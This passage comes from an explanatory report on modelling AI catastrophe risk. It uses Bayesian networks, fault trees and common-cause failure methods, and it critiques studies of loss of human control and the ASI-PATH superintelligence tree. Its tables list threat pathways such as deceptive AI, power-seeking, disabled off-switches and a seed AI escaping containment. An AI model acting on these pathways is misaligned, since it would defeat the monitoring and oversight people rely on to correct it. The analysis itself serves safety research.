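Each step's probability of success only had to be estimated for the case where the previous step had succeeded, because a failed step ends the attack. The goal was to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is the product of these probabilities.

As they acknowledge, an analyst therefore can't use the network to answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely success at one step is given success at another. In the running example, the chain's probabilities of 0.22, 0.373 and 0.466 are enough to calculate 0.0382, but the chain doesn't include the 0.18 probability that monitoring fails after testing has worked. Without that number, an analyst can't calculate how often monitoring fails overall, or how likely it is that testing failed given that monitoring did. Similarly, a company that finds that an intruder has copied its data could not use the cyber network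 to work out how likely the intruder is to have gained administrator rights along the way.

The simplification can also affect the main result. Multiplying probabilities is exact only if each one is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Conditioning on the previous step alone is enough if an attacker can reach that step only by completing the others, or if the benchmark score accounts for all the correlation between steps. Otherwise the product can be wrong. In the running example, the probability that oversight fails is 0.466 given success at all the earlier steps, but 0.373 given only that monitoring failed. Using 0.373 would make the product 0.22 × 0.373 × 0.373 = 0.0306, which is 20% too low.

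When they ran the models, Murray and colleagues also accounted for correlation among each expert's estimates. Each expert had given a range for every quantity, and the program drew thousands of random values from these ranges. For each run, it picked one expert and drew every value from that person's ranges, which in effect makes the expert a further parent of every node. An expert who assumes weak defences without saying so will tend to give high numbers throughout, and this method keeps those numbers together instead of mixing them with those of a colleague who assumes strong defences.

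### Networks for risk thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to define risk thresholds. Many AI companies have published thresholds at which a model's abilities would call for stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues object that these are yes-or-no cut-offs with vague wording, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. They would break each threshold down into measurable variables, connect the variables in a network, and use it to calculate the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Society would still have to decide how much risk is intolerable.

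The worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get information or access. An illustrative network connects both attackers' advantages, such as the AI's command of language, and defences, such as email filtering, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. Another node, the increase in phishing due to AI, has four states and could depend on how available offensive AI tools are and on how well current methods detect phishing.

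Several of these nodes are background conditions, such as the availability of AI tools and weak email filters, which harm nobody by themselves but make attacks more likely. None of the nodes that Jackson and colleagues describe represents racing between developers or weak regulation. Regulation appears only as a possible response when the network shows that the risk has crossed a threshold. Racing could be a parent of tool availability, for example if hurried companies release models with weaker safeguards. Without such a node, someone could use the network to see what happens if tools become more available, but not how racing would affect their availability.

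The proposal is a method, not a finished model. Jackson and colleagues write that there is still no standard way to turn the results of AI tests into probabilities, but they collect evidence that could help fill in the probability tables. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages that an AI had researched and written automatically, compared with 12% for traditional messages. These two numbers could be the rows of a simple table, though people in an experiment may not behave like employees at work.

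They also suggest combining expert opinion with later data by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert says that testing fails in half of all races, and the analyst counts this as ten cases with five failures. If testing then fails in four of the next 20 races, the new estimate is (5 + 4) / (10 + 20) = 0.3. This updating changes the table itself, whereas entering a failed test as evidence changes only the probability that developers are racing now.

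Once the networks are finished, Jackson and colleagues plan for analysts to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes, vary the inputs to see which matter most, and set several nodes at once to explore a possible future. Working backwards requires complete tables, which the cyberattack networks lack.

### How much detail is worth having

Members of both teams later brought 22 experts together for a workshop on modelling AI risk. In their report, Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on which type of model, such as fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs or Bayesian networks, suits which class of risk. The choice is hard to reverse, and if two teams model the same risk in different ways, their results are hard to compare. The report also lists drawbacks of Bayesian networks, including their fast-growing tables and the ban on loops, which makes it hard to represent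 attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

According to the report, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Touzet and colleagues had already complained in 2025 that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events. The usual excuse is the amount of work, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten parameters have 45. The report warns that modelling the correlations can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

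A shared parent node avoids much of the work of specifying correlations between events. Ten yes-or-no events need ten probabilities if they are independent. With one yes-or-no parent they need 21, and those 21 numbers determine all 45 pairwise correlations. The analyst has to assume that the parent explains all the correlation between the events, which may be false, but treating the events as independent assumes there is no correlation at all.

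In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues had listed coping with scarce data as an advantage of Bayesian networks, citing their use for rare events such as ship collisions, although they accepted that the data might still be too thin for a complex network. Workshop participants also disagreed with some of this optimism, and doubted that extra complexity was justified when the evidence is sparse or biased. A detailed model can then look more accurate than it is, and its results can depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Both positions can be right, because a network will always produce an answer from guesses, but the quality of that answer depends on the quality of the guesses.

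In the running example, we can compare what each addition costs with how much it changes the answer:

| Model | Probabilities needed | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 3 | 0.0106 |
| Racing as a yes-or-no parent | 7 | 0.0382 |
| Racing with three levels | 11 | 0.0478 |

Adding racing as a parent requires four more numbers and more than triples the result. Splitting racing into three levels requires another four numbers and raises the result by a quarter. The extra level may not be worth having if nobody can say how moderate racing differs from intense racing, but that is a poor reason to leave racing out.

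## Why a shared condition makes safeguards fail together

In the running example, every device gives a 0.0382 probability that all three safeguards fail if the analyst links them through racing, and 0.0106 if the analyst treats them as independent. Both calculations use the same overall failure rate of 0.22 for each safeguard. The results differ because the linked calculation multiplies the three failure rates within each condition (racing or no racing) and then averages the products, while the independent calculation averages each safeguard's rate first and then multiplies.

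The correct calculation multiplies the failure probabilities within each state of the condition, then averages over the states. If c stands for a state of the condition, such as racing or no racing, then:

P(all fail) = the sum, over every state c, of P(c) × P(T | c) × P(M | c) × P(O | c)

The shortcut averages each safeguard separately and then multiplies the averages. For two safeguards, some algebra gives the exact difference. Let p be the probability of racing, and let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which racing raises the failure probabilities of testing and monitoring:

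P(T and M) = P(T) × P(M) + p × (1 − p) × d₁ × d₂

P(T and M) = 0.22 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0484 + 0.0336 = 0.082

The second term is the covariance of the two failure probabilities. It is zero if racing leaves either safeguard unaffected, or if the analyst already knows whether there is a race, because p is then 0 or 1. It is negative if racing makes one safeguard worse and the other better. In the earlier variant where a race led governments to staff the outside body properly, the shortcut gives 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.38 = 0.018, which is higher than the correct 0.011.

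To add oversight, we can treat "testing and monitoring both fail" as a single event. Racing raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.25, so the same formula applies:

P(T and M and O) = 0.082 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.0180 + 0.0202 = 0.0382

This step works for any number of safeguards. It also works for conditions with more than two levels if no safeguard gets better as the condition gets worse.

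The size of the error depends on how likely the condition is. The correct answer is 4.9 times the shortcut's when the probability of racing is 0.1, 3.6 times when it is 0.3, and 1.16 times when it is 0.9, because by then little uncertainty about the condition remains. Someone who is nearly certain of a race can therefore treat the safeguards as independent with little error, as long as they use the failure rates for a race.

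### Adding more safeguards

The error grows quickly with the number of safeguards. If each has the same failure probabilities as in the running example, the results are:

| Safeguards | P(all fail), assuming independence | P(all fail), with shared racing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.082 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.0106 | 0.0382 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0094 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 | 1,100 |

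As safeguards are added, each new one soon only halves the risk, because almost all the remaining catastrophes happen during a race, when the new safeguard fails half the time. The independence assumption wrongly implies that every new safeguard divides the risk by about 4.5.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, and nine of the ten add no protection. Even a rare shared condition can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose a condition holds one time in a hundred and raises each technique's failure probability to 0.5, while each technique's overall failure rate stays at 0.1. All ten then fail about once in 100,000 cases, roughly 100,000 times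 as often as under independence.

Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for aligning AI (training or designing it to avoid harmful behaviour) against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Techniques that take few resources to add to current systems, such as training on human ratings or on feedback from another AI, share almost all of these failure conditions. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses require a lot of resources. They are "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI to learn from.

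Their main weakness, also on the list, is that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept a "safety tax", meaning the money or performance given up for safety. Dung and Mai expect private companies to resist it for fear of falling behind. Racing makes each safeguard worse and, if they are right, also pushes developers towards safeguards that tend to fail together. The running example leaves out this second effect.

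Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis highly exploratory. It contains no failure rates, so it can't show how strongly the failures of any two techniques are correlated. They also leave out monitoring and governance, which they consider promising partly because these differ so much from the techniques they compared.

They often advise preferring a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often. In the running example, suppose we replace oversight with a safeguard that fails 30% of the time whether or not developers are racing. This is worse than oversight's overall failure rate of 22%, but the probability of catastrophe falls by about a third, to 0.082 × 0.3 = 0.0246. The replacement would reduce the risk as long as it failed less than 46.6% of the time, which is how often oversight fails when testing and monitoring have both failed.

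### When a single failure is enough

The effect reverses if one failure is enough to cause the harm. The chance that at least one of the three safeguards fails is:

With shared racing: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5³) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.45

Assuming independence: 1 − 0.78³ = 0.53

The average number of failures is 0.66 in both cases. A shared condition only changes how they are distributed:

| Number of safeguards that fail | Assuming independence | With shared racing |
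|---|---|---|
| None | 0.475 | 0.548 |
| One | 0.402 | 0.283 |
| Two | 0.113 | 0.131 |
| Three | 0.011 | 0.038 |

Most of the double and triple failures happen in racing worlds, so more of the other worlds have no failures. Assuming independence therefore usually understates the risk at an AND gate, where several safeguards must all fail, and overstates it at an OR gate, where any one failure is enough. Large trees contain both kinds of gate, so the errors can partly cancel.

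In the table, an industry with a shared condition has fewer single failures than one with independent safeguards, so it looks safer to anyone who judges by past incidents, even though its risk of catastrophe is 3.6 times as high.

### Lump-sum terms for common causes

Nuclear engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen stress in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat the purpose of having backups. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in an early guide that most recent plant studies had found that these failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

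An analyst can model a common cause explicitly, by putting it in the tree as its own event, or implicitly, with a lump-sum term for all shared causes together. The simplest lump-sum method is the beta-factor model. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, it assumes that every component in a group fails when the common cause occurs. The factor β is the share of each component's failures that come from common causes. If each component has a total failure probability of Q, then for three components, ignoring a small overlap:

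P(all three fail) = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)³

In the running example Q is 0.22, and setting β to 0.143 gives 0.0315 + 0.0067 = 0.0382. One extra number has replaced the whole description of racing. But we chose that number to fit three safeguards, and it gives the wrong answer for any other number:

| Safeguards that must all fail | Racing modelled explicitly | Beta-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
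| 3 | 0.0382 | 0.0382 |
| 4 | 0.0188 | 0.0327 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0315 |

The error comes from assuming that a common cause always defeats every safeguard. Racing makes each safeguard fail half the time, so a fourth safeguard would halve the risk. In the beta-factor model, the fourth safeguard barely helps, and no number of safeguards brings the risk below 0.0315. A company using that model might wrongly decide that further safeguards aren't worth the money.

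An analyst also can't use the lump sum to find out what would happen if the race ended. The failures are independent given the state of the race, so once the analyst learns that state, β should drop to zero and Q should change to 0.5 or 0.1. Nuclear analysts have met a similar difficulty when investigating real failures. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) considers cases where equipment fails and investigators also find a deficient process, such as poor maintenance. An industry-wide average β doesn't use that information. More recent methods take causes into account. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) covers one that builds the causes of failure into the estimates of common-cause parameters.

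The lump sum works better for causes that nobody has identified, or that are too numerous to model one by one, but it needs data. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, explain that common-cause failures at nuclear plants are so rare that countries have to pool their operating experience to understand them. AI developers have no comparable record of failed safeguards, so a β for AI would be a guess. An expert may find it easier to guess how often testing fails in a race than what share of testing failures come from causes that would also defeat monitoring and oversight.

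Analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. A report by NRC staff and Idaho National Laboratory describes a group as components with a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An analyst who groups by technical similarity could easily leave testing, monitoring and oversight separate, because the circumstances they share are organisational. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that AI developers are largely responsible for both testing before release and monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. A budget cut at one developer could therefore weaken both testing and monitoring.

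For AI, it makes sense to model racing and any other known condition explicitly, and to add a small lump-sum term for the rest. The lump sum must exclude failures that the known conditions already explain. If we kept β at 0.143 and applied it separately with and without racing, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.0555, about 45% too high, because the model would count racing's effect twice.

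### Uncertainty about the numbers

A race could occur in some years and not in others. An analyst may also be unsure about a number that doesn't vary, such as how often testing fails during a race. In a draft of its guidance on uncertainty, NRC calls the first kind aleatory, meaning it comes from randomness in events, and the second epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. More study can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

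A long enough record would show whether racing comes and goes or the safeguards simply have a fixed but unknown failure rate. In the first case, triple failures would cluster in the racing years. In the second, failures would not cluster, and the rate could be estimated more accurately as the record grew. The distinction is less clear for a single coming year, because the 0.3 probability of racing could describe either how often races happen or uncertainty about next year.

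Lack of knowledge can link safeguards too. Russell and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical pumps at a nuclear plant. The pumps fail independently, but the analyst takes the failure probability q for both from the same data. If that figure is too high for one pump, it is too high for the other by the same amount. Engineers call this a state-of-knowledge correlation. Russell and colleagues trace the idea to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, which calls it a "lack of knowledge" dependency. They consider that name too narrow, because the correlation arises whenever analysts use one data set for several components.

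The probability that both pumps fail is q × q, and its average is:

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

The same covariance formula applies here, with uncertainty about the number q instead of about a condition. Squaring the best estimate of q therefore underestimates the probability that both pumps fail, even though the pumps are independent.

The effect is easiest to see in a simulation. Analysts usually handle uncertain inputs with the Monte Carlo method, in which a program draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Suppose that the failure probability of safeguards under racing is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, so that the average is still 0.5. The program can draw one value for all three safeguards or a separate value for each:

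| Values drawn | Average of P(catastrophe given racing) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each safeguard | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Once for all three | 0.185 | 0.158 |

Drawing the values separately often pairs a high value for testing with a low value for monitoring, so the errors partly cancel. The result is too low and looks more certain than it is. If the three estimates are right or wrong together, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.185 + 0.0007 = 0.056, compared with the original 0.0382.

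When a model adds several risks together, correlation between their errors does not change the average total, only its spread. If six equal and equally uncertain risks share their errors, drawing their values separately makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.4 times too small.

Software has long been able to prevent this. In IRRAS, an analyst puts related events in the same "correlation class", and the program uses one random value for the whole class in each run. The final 2017 version of the NRC guidance recommends the same approach. It warns that ignoring the correlation understates both the average risk and its uncertainty, and can lead a program to discard accident combinations that it wrongly calculates as negligible. It adds that a model should include both correlation classes and common-cause groups, which are different. A common-cause group might contain the pumps of one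 system, while a correlation class might contain every pump of that type in the plant.

AI risk models rely more on expert estimates than on equipment data, but one expert's estimates can also share an error. Murray and colleagues therefore drew all the values in a run from the same expert.

### A 2026 estimate of loss of control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) shows what happens without such links. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which places a central event between its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers along each path. The central event is that humans lose control of an advanced AI by 2070.

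The left side has six threats. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers, and the probability of each path is the product of these numbers. The appendix gives the following central values:

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | Containment 0.60, compute limits 0.40, alignment 0.45 | 0.016 |
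| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Testing and audits 0.50, international governance 0.55, compute limits 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Deceptive AI | 0.20 | Training to accept correction 0.60, monitoring 0.50, alignment 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Locked-in values | 0.12 | Oversight of updates 0.55, monitoring 0.50, alignment 0.45 | 0.015 |
| Disabled off-switches | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65, backup switches 0.60, compute limits 0.40 | 0.022 |
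| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 12.4%. The study gives each input a range and runs 1,000 simulations, which produce a median of 12.8% and a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is remarkably narrow for a forecast of something that has never happened. The study contrasts it with an expert survey that ranged from 10% to 80%. It treats the narrowness as a sign of consistency and of robustness under its assumptions, but the narrowness is better explained by the program drawing every input separately, so that high values for some threats cancelled low values for others. Many of the inputs come from the same few reports and surveys, often inferred where the source gave no direct figure. If one of those sources is too optimistic, several inputs will be too low together.

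The study's own sensitivity analysis supports this. Moving all six starting probabilities to the bottom of their ranges gives a total of 8.2%, and moving them all to the top gives 17.9%. These are extremes, so they aren't directly comparable with a 90% interval. For a fairer comparison, we used the appendix to draw the six starting probabilities with perfectly shared errors, holding every barrier at its central value. By our calculation, this gives a 90% interval of 9.6% to 16.4%, more than twice as wide as the published one, even with no uncertainty about the barriers. Perfectly shared errors and fully independent errors are both extreme assumptions.

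The study also treats the barriers as independent, although compute limits and alignment each appear under three threats, and governance and monitoring each appear under two. This repetition by itself has little effect on the total. For example, power-seeking and misuse both depend on international governance. If governance fails either for both threats or for neither, the chance that at least one of them leads to loss of control falls slightly, from 4.41% to 4.37%, because either threat alone is enough to cause it.

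Links between barriers on the same path matter more, because all of those barriers have to fail. Weak governance would probably also weaken compute limits and access control, since both need someone to enforce them. The study has no such link, so we have added one using invented numbers. Suppose that governance is weak in half of all worlds, and that this raises the failure probabilities of international governance, compute limits and access control by 0.2, while strong governance lowers them by 0.2. Every barrier keeps its average from the appendix:

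| Threat | Independent barriers | Weak governance | Strong governance | Average with the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.98% | 4.05% | 0.63% | 2.34% |
| Malicious misuse | 2.48% | 4.88% | 0.88% | 2.88% |
| Total | 4.46% | 8.93% | 1.51% | 5.22% |

The link raises the total for these two threats by 17%. This is much less than the factor of 3.6 in the running example, mainly because the barriers already fail about half the time and only one or two on each path depend on governance. The error could be larger, though. If all the barriers on each path tended to fail together as much as their average failure rates allow, the study's method would give about 38% instead of 12.4%. The true figure for the study's inputs could be anywhere up to about 38%, depending on correlations that nobody has measured.

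The same link affects the right side of the diagram, where international governance appears again as a barrier against human disempowerment or extinction. In our example, learning that power-seeking has led to loss of control raises the probability that governance is weak from 50% to 87%, so a barrier that depends on governance is much less likely to work. The study doesn't capture this effect because it treats the two sides as independent.

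The study itself lists the independence of the barriers as an assumption, describes its inputs as subjective and highly uncertain, and states that correlated failures could make the risk higher than estimated. It also attributes the slightly longer upper tail of its results partly to the possibility of correlated failures. But the simulation contained no correlated failures, so the tail must come from the shapes of the input ranges and from multiplying them.

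The study also lists the assumption that the six threats are mutually exclusive with negligible overlap, so it adds their probabilities. The starting probabilities total 0.89 at their central values but 1.28 at the top of their ranges, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't total more than 1. Treating the threats as independent would lower the result only slightly, from 12.4% to 11.8%.

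The severity score has a larger problem, because its formula multiplies by the probability that humans lose control even though the score is supposed to assume they already have. The study reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that the barriers on the right side work well in most scenarios. Without the extra factor, the appendix values give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds the severities of six consequences that could happen together. The low score mostly reflects the 87% chance that humans keep control, so it is not evidence that those barriers would work.

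## Fault trees joined to a network of upstream influences

The loss-of-control estimate had no link between barriers that depend on the same governments. An analyst can add such a link by keeping a fault tree for the proximate events and placing a small Bayesian network of background conditions upstream, with arrows from the conditions to the basic events at the bottom of the tree. Converting the whole tree into a network would give the same answer, but keeping the tree preserves its gates and minimal cut sets, which engineers know how to check.

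The calculation has four steps:

1. Build the fault tree for the proximate events as usual.
2. Build the network, and give each basic event a table with its probability for every combination of the conditions that point to it.
3. Take one joint state of those conditions, such as "racing, with weak regulation", read the probabilities from the tables and solve the tree. Repeat this for every other joint state.
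4. Multiply each result by the probability of its joint state, which comes from the network, and add up the products.

P(top event) = the sum, over every joint state s, of P(s) × P(top event | s)

Suppose regulation in the running example is weak with probability 0.5. Developers race with probability 0.5 under weak regulation and 0.1 under strong regulation, so the overall probability of racing is still 0.3. Weak regulation also makes oversight fail more often, but the overall probability that oversight fails is still 0.5 with racing and 0.1 without it. Testing and monitoring still depend only on racing.

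| Racing? | Regulation | P(joint state) | P(oversight fails) | P(catastrophe given the state) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 | 0.0344 |
| Yes | Strong | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0031 |
| No | Weak | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 0.0005 |
| No | Strong | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

The total probability of catastrophe is again 0.0382. The combined model also gives the probability under weak regulation (0.070) and strong regulation (0.0067), although the fault tree contains no event called "regulation".

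The number of times the analyst has to solve the tree depends only on the conditions with arrows into it. If ten more conditions influenced racing and regulation, the network would grow, but the analyst would still only have to solve the tree four times.

*Efficient Inference on Generalized Fault Diagrams* (Shachter and Bertrand, 1987) describes a model of this kind and a way to reduce the work further. In its worked example, eight linked variables remain after some simplification, with 256 possible joint states. Shachter and Bertrand fix only two of the eight, each in its own part of the diagram, and handle the others with ordinary probability calculations. They also keep each gate as a gate instead of writing out its probability table, so that a program can detect immediately when one input determines the output.

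### Hybrid causal logic on oil platforms

Engineers developed the best-known version of this combination, hybrid causal logic, mainly for aviation. It has three layers: an event tree or similar diagram for the sequence of events, fault trees for the events in that sequence, and a Bayesian network for the human and organisational causes behind them. Wang (2007) worked out algorithms for it in *Hybrid Causal Logic Methodology for Risk Assessment* and helped build its software.

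*On the use of the hybrid causal logic method* (Røed, Mosleh and colleagues, 2009) adapted the method to Norwegian oil and gas platforms. Standard risk analyses described a typical platform, but managers wanted answers about their own, such as whether to extend the annual shutdown to reduce time pressure or keep the tight schedule and use experienced people.

The case study concerns a leak after workers inspect a pipe and refit its flanges (the joints between sections) incorrectly. Three barriers can catch the mistake: the technician's own check, a check by someone else, and a leak test before the pipe goes back into use. Each barrier has a fault tree with three basic events. These include mistakes, such as a checker missing the badly fitted flange, and omissions, such as nobody carrying out a test that the work programme requires.

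Røed and colleagues first list the influences on each basic event separately. Time pressure, the technician's training and the work permit each appear under several events. Røed and colleagues then merge the duplicates, so that time pressure, for example, becomes a single node with arrows to all the events it affects. Like racing in the running example, time pressure on a platform makes several checks worse at once.

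For that reason, Røed and colleagues warn that solving the network and the trees separately does not give an exact answer. In the running example, the separate method would give 0.0106 again. They allow it as an approximation. It becomes exact if the analyst knows the state of every shared influence.

Filling in the tables is the hardest part. Each influence has six grades, from "a" (much better than the reference level) to "f" (unacceptable). How well workers carry out the leak test depends on four other influences, so its table has 6⁵ = 7,776 entries. Røed and colleagues replace these with five judgements. Four are weights for how much each parent matters. The fifth is how much more likely the top grade is than an average one when every parent has the top grade. A formula then fills in the table:

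P(grade j) is proportional to e^(−R × Zⱼ)

Here Zⱼ is the weighted average distance, in grades, between grade j and the grades of the parents. R comes from the fifth judgement. If experts say the top grade is 20 times as likely as the average one, R is 1.5.

For basic events, the method starts from a failure probability for average conditions and multiplies it by up to 10 if conditions are bad, or by as little as 0.1 if they are good. A leak test that misses 0.1% of leaks under average conditions would miss 1% under the worst. This works only for small probabilities, because a safeguard that normally fails 22% of the time would be given an impossible failure probability of 220% under the worst conditions.

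The formula also treats improvement and deterioration symmetrically. Under it, a workforce with poor training and poor managers is as likely to have an excellent attitude to safety as a workforce with the best training and managers is to have a terrible one. Røed and colleagues expect most experts to consider the excellent attitude the less likely of the two, and suggest a correction that adds complexity. Their case study shows how to build the model but doesn't calculate the probability of a leak.

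### Crews, shipyards and regulators

Trucco, Cagno and colleagues (2008), in *A Bayesian Belief Network modelling of organisational factors in risk analysis*, traced influences further upstream, to regulators. They note that the official report on the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge attributed it to a systematic change in how the operators behaved under economic pressure in a very competitive market, rather than to a coincidence of independent failures.

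The fault tree covers a high-speed ship colliding with another vessel in open sea. Sixty-four of its basic events (38 human errors and 26 technical failures) connect to a network describing the ship's operator, the shipyard, the port, the regulators and the environment. Six experts estimated the probabilities in the network.

Accident statistics already give a rough probability for many basic events, so Trucco and colleagues ask experts how to adjust it. They put the question backwards: given that the helmsman made an error, how likely is it that the crew was knowledgeable, the ship's recorded position was correct and the GPS was working? The experts said 5%. For the opposite combination, an ignorant crew with a wrong position and a broken GPS, they said 25%. Bayes' rule turns such answers into failure probabilities:

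P(error | conditions) = P(error) × P(conditions | error) / P(conditions)

If the worst combination holds 5% of the time, for example, a helmsman's error is five times as likely as usual when it does.

This question is probably easier for people who have investigated accidents. But the expert's answer and the probability of the conditions come from different questions, so they may be inconsistent. In the running example, 68% of testing failures happen during a race, and the formula correctly gives the probability that testing fails in a race as 0.22 × 0.68 / 0.3 = 0.5. If the network put the probability of racing at 0.1, the same 68% would give a probability of 1.5, which is impossible. When failures are rare, an inconsistency may instead produce a wrong probability below 1, which is harder to notice.

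Trucco and colleagues found that crew performance affected all 25 of the basic events they judged critical. They then compared good and bad crews, and good and bad regulation by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), in Mediterranean and North Sea conditions. Crew characteristics affected the probability of collision about ten times as much as the IMO's rules and operators' compliance with them did. The crew mattered even more in the North Sea's rough weather, and compliance with the rules helped less when the crew was good.

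These results describe what six experts believe, and the study does not test them against actual collisions. The network also has no node for competition or economic pressure, despite what Trucco and colleagues say about Zeebrugge. If commercial pressure leads operators to hire worse crews and ignore rules, the model shows the effects of both but can't trace them to their common cause.

### ASI-PATH

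The superintelligence fault tree by Barrett and Baum, which they call ASI-PATH, is part of a model of this type. They circulated it in 2016, and a journal published it in 2017. It concerns a "seed" AI that improves itself repeatedly until it becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Its six necessary conditions are:

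- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
- Humans create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Below the six conditions, Barrett and Baum divide seed AI creation, containment and human attempts at goal safety into more specific routes. For example, someone might create a seed AI by copying a human brain in software. That requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital form and running the simulation, so the three steps go under an AND gate. A seed AI could also be an AI that specializes in AI research, or it could emerge from a network of simpler AIs.

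The upstream part is an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network that also contains decision nodes. A decision node stands for something that people choose, so it has options instead of probabilities. ASI-PATH has five:

| Decision | What it influences in the tree |
|---|---|
| Set up boards to review risky research | Each route to a seed AI, and the chance that developers use no containment on a superintelligence |
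| Encourage safety research | Each way in which attempts to make the AI's goals safe can fail |
| Enhance human abilities | Each way in which a slow takeoff can get past its limits |
| Confine the AI | The AI's escape from containment |
| Use other AIs to enforce limits | The AI's escape from containment |

Review boards influence two of the six conditions, seed AI creation and containment failure. Both have to hold for a catastrophe, so the boards can make them dependent, just as racing does with the three safeguards. Someone deciding whether to set up the boards can handle this by solving the tree once for each option. A forecaster who doesn't know what others will decide has to average the two results for the whole tree, rather than average each condition's probability separately.

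### One arrow or thirty

Barrett and Baum drew separate arrows from review boards to the nodes at the bottom of the tree, rather than one arrow to "seed AI is created", because boards may work better against some projects than others. A board could probably find a large project to build an AI modelled on the brain, but it might have little effect on AI that emerges from the internet.

This example, with invented numbers, illustrates what a single arrow would lose. Suppose a seed AI can come from a large project, with probability 0.3, or from a network, with probability 0.2, and the two are independent. Suppose also that boards cut the first probability to 0.1 and don't affect the second. The chance of a seed AI then falls from 0.44 to 0.28, a 36% reduction that a single arrow could represent correctly.

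Now suppose new technology raises the chance of the network route to 0.6. With separate arrows, boards reduce the calculated chance of a seed AI from 0.72 to 0.64, or by 11%. An analyst who used a single arrow and kept the old 36% reduction would get 0.46. The overall effect of the boards depends on how much of the risk comes through routes they don't affect, and the gates can account for this only if the arrows are separate.

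A single arrow from boards to an OR gate's output also changes the gate. An OR gate's output depends only on its inputs, so the gate would then need a probability table, and its cut sets would no longer describe exactly what causes the event.

Separate arrows require more estimates, including 30 for safety research alone. Barrett and Baum distinguish three ways of trying to make an AI's goals safe: mathematical proof, training the AI as it improves itself, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, someone implements it badly, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these failures can happen before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30.

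With 30 arrows, the analyst needs 60 probabilities, because each bottom node needs one with safety research and one without it. A single arrow would need only two. Barrett and Baum suggest that encouraging research might easily persuade developers to attempt a proof before takeoff, but might do little about a faulty theory of training once takeoff has begun, because there may be no time to develop a better one. Probably no one has 30 distinct opinions of this kind. A reasonable compromise is to start with the same influence for every arrow and change it only where someone can give a reason, much as Røed and colleagues start from default values.

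### When nobody knows which gate is right

For one part of the tree, Barrett and Baum don't know how the failures combine. Developers could make a seed AI's goals safe before launch, keep its goals stable, make it open to correction, or take some other measure. They could also take measures during takeoff. Any one of these measures might be enough, or all of them might be necessary.

Barrett and Baum mark two gates "AND/OR?" because they are uncertain which type applies. The gates' inputs are failures of safety measures, so AND means that any one measure is enough for safety, and OR means that all of them are necessary. Barrett and Baum suggest solving the tree for each combination of gate types, perhaps with a probability for each combination, which treats gate type as another upstream node.

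If each of the four measures before launch fails with probability 0.5, and so do the measures during takeoff, the possible results are:

| Before launch | Before launch and during takeoff | P(human attempts fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four measures is enough | Success at either stage is enough | 0.03 |
| All four measures are necessary | Success at either stage is enough | 0.47 |
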